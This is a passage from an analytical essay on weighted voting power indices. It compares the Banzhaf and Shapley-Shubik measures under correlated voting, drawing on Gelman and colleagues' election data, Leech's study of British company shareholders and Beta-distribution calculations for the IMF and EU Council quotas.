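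The assumption that members vote yes with probability one half is a bigger problem here than the assumption that they vote independently. In the body of ten two-vote members and ten one-vote members, with 26 of the 30 votes needed, a two-vote member is 1.62 times as likely to be critical as a one-vote member if each member votes yes independently with probability one half, and 0.09% of proposals pass. If the probability is 85% and the votes are still independent, the ratio is 2.00 and 53% of proposals pass. The Banzhaf index equalises power at a high quota because, under its assumptions, support is typically far below the quota.

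Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss model, in which citizens vote independently with probability one half, against election results. Under that model, the gap between two parties, as a percentage of the vote, would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of voters $n$ grew. In American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the state-by-state gaps shrank only in proportion to $n^{-0.16}$. The relationship was similarly weak in elections to state legislatures, to both houses of Congress and in European countries.

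Gelman and colleagues then removed the national swing from each presidential election and randomly assigned the 435 congressional districts to imaginary states. The exponent became $-0.494$, almost exactly the value expected from coin tossing. Large electorates therefore fail to produce reliably close elections because opinion moves together across whole regions and countries.

The evidence from Gelman and colleagues concerns citizens, not governments on a council, so it bears most directly on the square-root rule for weights. They find that a citizen's chance of deciding an election falls roughly in proportion to $n^{-0.9}$, where $n$ is the number of voters. A country with four times the population of another would then deserve about 3.5 times the weight, not the double weight that the square-root rule gives it. They conclude that weights proportional to population are basically fair. Anyone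 who supports the Jagiellonian compromise because it equalises citizens' influence has to answer this objection. The objection does not affect the compromise's other attraction, that the member states' Banzhaf shares closely match their weights.

Garrett and Tsebelis object instead that power indices either ignore what governments want or account for it in ways that give unstable results, and that they leave out the procedure, including who sets the agenda. Leech replies that the indices are tools for designing institutions and are not meant to model behaviour. A constitution should not give a country more votes because its present government is isolated. Gelman and colleagues agree on this point, noting that nobody proposes extra electoral votes for Utah or Massachusetts to make up for their distance from the political centre.

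Procedure is harder to set aside because it is part of the rules. Felsenthal and Machover argue that an index can still describe power within the Council, and that analysts can combine several voting bodies into one larger model. But Napel and Widgrén (2011), in *Strategic vs. Non-strategic Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers*, compared traditional indices with an analysis of how governments would act strategically under the EU's consultation procedure. The two approaches gave different results about power, although both took the viewpoint of someone designing a constitution. A power index alone is therefore not enough to judge a reform that changes who may propose or amend as well as the quota.

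Even if an index should ignore preferences, it has to assign a probability to each way the members might divide. Leech defends equal probabilities by appealing to each voter's right to choose either way. Gelman and colleagues answer that a model can treat every voter alike and still let their votes be correlated, so treating voters equally does not require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. Garrett and Tsebelis make the related point in their rejoinder, *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999), that a uniform distribution over "states of the world" gives results that depend on how one divides up the states.

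The Banzhaf index treats all coalitions as equally likely, so in a body of ten members an even split is about 250 times as likely as unanimous support. The Shapley-Shubik index treats all numbers of supporters as equally likely, so these two outcomes have the same probability. Not knowing the members' preferences is no reason to choose one assumption over the other.

### Influence and prizes

Felsenthal and Machover would choose between the indices by asking what members vote about. In most councils, a decision affects everyone, including those who voted against it, and a member's power is its influence over whether the proposal passes. They call this *I-power* and quantify it with the absolute Banzhaf measure, with shares as a by-product. In other bodies, the winners divide a fixed prize among themselves, as parties do when they form a government and distribute the ministries. Felsenthal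 and Machover call a member's expected share of the prize *P-power*, which exists only as a share. They see the Shapley-Shubik index as an attempt to measure it.

Coleman had drawn the same distinction in 1971. According to Leech, he objected that the Shapley-Shubik index scores a win as 1 and a loss as 0, then treats the 1 as a quantity that the winners can divide. Passing a resolution usually has its own consequences, which the winners cannot divide as they please. Coleman also saw little reason to treat outcomes as orderings of the members.

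Coleman's objection to dividing the prize is convincing for the IMF and the EU Council, where most decisions set a policy or commit all the members. The objection to orderings is weaker. Felsenthal and Machover also reject the random order as a model of how coalitions form, citing Shapley and Shubik's own remark that it was "just a convenient conceptual device". Holler (2001), in a reply also called *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, defends the random order as a way to represent preferences from behind a veil of ignorance.

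The Shapley-Shubik index can also be derived without orderings, by averaging over an unknown probability of voting yes that all members share. Under this derivation, a Shapley-Shubik share measures influence and involves no prize or bargaining. The distinction between influence and prizes therefore does not settle which index a council should use. The council still has to judge how alike its members' votes are likely to be.

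### A test on company shareholders

Empirical evidence about power is scarce because nobody can observe how often a member would have changed the outcome. Leech therefore studied companies, where investors and regulators have long had views on how large a shareholding gives control. The sample was 444 large British companies without a majority shareholder, with every holding above 0.25% recorded in 1985 or 1986. Since the smaller holdings were unknown, Leech calculated both indices twice, first assuming that as few shareholders as possible held the remaining shares, then that infinitely many did.

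Leech drew the criteria partly from Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, whose 1932 study of who controlled large American corporations in the 1920s put the threshold for working control at about 20% of the votes. The London Stock Exchange's rules defined a controlling shareholder as one with 30%. Leech therefore required the largest shareholder's power to be close to 100% almost always when that shareholder held more than 30% of the votes, often between 20% and 30%, sometimes between 15% and 20%, and virtually never below 15%. The table counts the companies in which that power was at least 95%. Ranges in the table show the results under the two treatments of small holdings.

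| Largest holding, % of votes | Companies | Shapley-Shubik share of 95% or more | Banzhaf share of 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 19 | 2–3 | 18 |
| 30–40 | 30 | 0 | 11–14 |
| 20–30 | 85 | 0 | 4–10 |
| 15–20 | 42 | 0 | 0–3 |
| Under 15 | 268 | 0 | 0 |

The Banzhaf index also responded more than the Shapley-Shubik index to the size of rival shareholdings. The largest shareholders of Sun Life and Liberty each had between 22% and 23% of the votes, but Sun Life's second-largest shareholder had 3.5%, while Liberty's had almost as much as its largest. With the small holdings concentrated, the largest shareholder's Banzhaf share was 98% in Sun Life and 20% in Liberty, whereas the Shapley-Shubik shares were 28% and 25%.

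Leech concluded that the Shapley-Shubik index fails as a measure of shareholders' power and that the evidence gives no reason to reject the Banzhaf index. The first conclusion follows almost automatically from the criteria, because the formula for one large member implies that a lone large shareholder needs nearly 49% of the votes to reach 95% of the Shapley-Shubik power. The second is generous to the Banzhaf index, because it requires reading "often" loosely enough to cover 4 to 10 companies out of 85.

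Leech also used a simple majority for every company in the test. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* cites the test as a reason to leave the Shapley-Shubik index out of its study of the IMF at quotas up to 87%. The test supports using the Banzhaf index for the IMF's ordinary decisions, where one large member faces many small ones and the quota is a half, but it is not evidence about supermajorities, where the coin-toss assumption is least plausible.

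Other tests have had mixed results. Leech mentions William Riker's 1959 study of the French National Assembly, which found that deputies who changed parties did not gain Shapley-Shubik power. Leech also mentions a study by Steven Brams of disputes between the two houses of Congress, whose results favoured the Banzhaf index. In the laboratory experiment *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, participants traded votes in online chat rooms. Two standard indices matched the measured power, while other indices and plain vote shares did not.

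### Letting members' votes resemble one another

Since the choice of index depends on how alike the votes are, a reformer can vary that assumption and see whether the verdict on the reform changes. Suppose that all members vote yes with a common probability $p$, drawn afresh for each proposal from the distribution with density proportional to

$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{a-1}.$$

This is the Beta$(a,a)$ distribution, which is symmetric around one half. If $a=1$, every value of $p$ is equally likely and the calculation gives the Shapley-Shubik index. As $a$ grows, $p$ stays closer to one half, and the result approaches the Banzhaf index. Two members vote the same way with probability

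$$s = \frac{a+1}{2a+1},$$

so a record of past votes gives a rough value for $a$, namely $(1-s)/(2s-1)$. A record of formal votes probably overstates agreement, because proposals that divide the members often never reach a vote.

In the body of ten two-vote and ten one-vote members, the quota is 26 of the 30 votes, or about 85%. A two-vote member is critical when the other members voting no have three or four votes in total, and a one-vote member is critical when they have exactly four. The table shows the number of coalitions in which each type of member is critical, by how many of the 19 other members vote no.

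| Others voting no | Two-vote member critical | One-vote member critical |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 126 | 45 |
| 3 | 525 | 360 |
| 4 | 210 | 126 |

With coin tosses every coalition has the same probability, so the ratio of the members' powers is $861/531 = 1.62$. Under the Beta distribution, a particular coalition with $k+1$ of the others voting no is

$$\frac{a+k}{a+18-k}$$

times as likely as one with $k$ voting no. For $a=10$, a coalition with three others voting no is $12/26$ times as likely as one with two, and a coalition with four is $13/25$ times as likely as one with three. Taking the probability of a coalition with two as 1, the two-vote member's total is $126 + 0.462\times525 + 0.24\times210 = 418.7$ and the one-vote member's is 241.4. The ratio is 1.73.

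The next table repeats the calculation for other values of $a$. Its last column shows how much of the total power passes from the two-vote members to the one-vote members when the quota rises from 16 votes to 26.

| $a$ | Two members vote alike, % | Proposals that pass at 26 votes, % | Power ratio at 26 votes | Power moved, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 75 | 26.2 | 2.05 | 0.3 |
| 1 (Shapley-Shubik) | 66.7 | 16.9 | 2.00 | 0.8 |
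| 2 | 60 | 8.9 | 1.92 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 54.5 | 2.8 | 1.81 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 52.4 | 1.1 | 1.73 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 50.5 | 0.2 | 1.65 | 4.9 |
| Infinite (Banzhaf) | 50 | 0.09 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

The change has the same direction at every value of $a$ in the table, but its size varies greatly. If two members agree on 60% of proposals, the one-vote members gain 1.6 points, less than a third of the Banzhaf figure. The shift reaches five points only if members agree hardly more often than they would by chance.

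The conclusion about levels of power also changes. With $a=1$, a two-vote member's chance of deciding the outcome stays at about 6.7% when the quota rises from 16 votes to 26, whereas under coin tossing it falls almost to zero.

The effect of $a$ also depends on the size of the body. The Beta model is equivalent to one in which the members vote in turn, each voting yes with probability

$$\frac{a + \text{yes votes so far}}{2a + \text{votes so far}}.$$

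It therefore acts like $2a$ earlier votes, evenly split, that pull everyone towards one half. With $a=10$, that is 20 earlier votes, which matter a great deal in a body of 20. With 100 members of each kind and the same $a$, the tilting method used earlier gives a ratio of about 1.9 at an 85% quota, compared with 1.73 for ten of each. For any fixed $a$, the ratio tends to 2 as the body grows. So in a large body without a dominant member, the equalisation that the Banzhaf index shows at high quotas holds only if the members' votes are almost perfectly independent.

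### The same check with a dominant member

The IMF is more sensitive to $a$. The earlier argument for the Shapley-Shubik share of one large member extends to the Beta distribution if we treat the other members as very numerous and very small. At an 85% quota, the United States is critical when at least 82% of the other members' votes are in favour, which in this limit happens when $p$ exceeds 0.82. The others' chances of being critical add up to $0.82 f(0.82)$, where $f$ is the density of $p$, because a small member is critical only when the United States votes yes and the rest are just short of the quota.

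For $a=2$ the density is $6p(1-p)$. The United States is critical with probability 8.5% and the other members' probabilities add up to 72.5%, so its share is $8.5/(8.5+72.5)$, or 10.5%. Similar calculations give the rest of the first three rows below. The last row gives exact Banzhaf shares.

| $a$ | US share at 50%, % | US share at 85%, % | Proposals that pass at 85%, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 19.5 | 29.1 | 26 |
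| 1 (Shapley-Shubik) | 19.7 | 18.0 | 16 |
| 2 | 20.2 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| Infinite (Banzhaf) | 23.3 | 2.9 | about 0.001 |

The first three rows may be off by a point or two because Japan, China and the large European members are not tiny, but the differences in the table are much larger than that. Raising the quota from 50% to 85% roughly halves the American share if two members agree on 60% of proposals, but raises it by about half if they agree on 75%. When most proposals have broad support, the United States can often block one that the other members would pass, while a small country's vote matters only if the total is almost exactly at the quota.

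The American Shapley-Shubik share therefore holds steady as a special feature of $a=1$, while the American Banzhaf share collapses when $a$ is very large. Neither result is a safe basis for predicting how a different quota would change the American share. The fall in the power to act is far more dependable, and the veto does not depend on $a$. At every value of $a$ in the table, at most 26% of proposals pass at an 85% quota, compared with half at a simple majority.

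Gelman and colleagues point out that a common $p$ is unrealistic for elections because the probability of a yes vote varies from voter to voter. In a council it may vary between lasting groups, such as creditors and borrowers, whereas the Beta distribution makes every pair of members equally likely to agree. If the record shows stable blocs, a better check is to give each bloc its own $p$ and do the calculation twice, first with the blocs' probabilities independent and then with them equal. With more than a few blocs, simulation is easier than formulas. Each run draws the probabilities, simulates every member's vote and records who is critical, and the runs are repeated at the old and the new quota.
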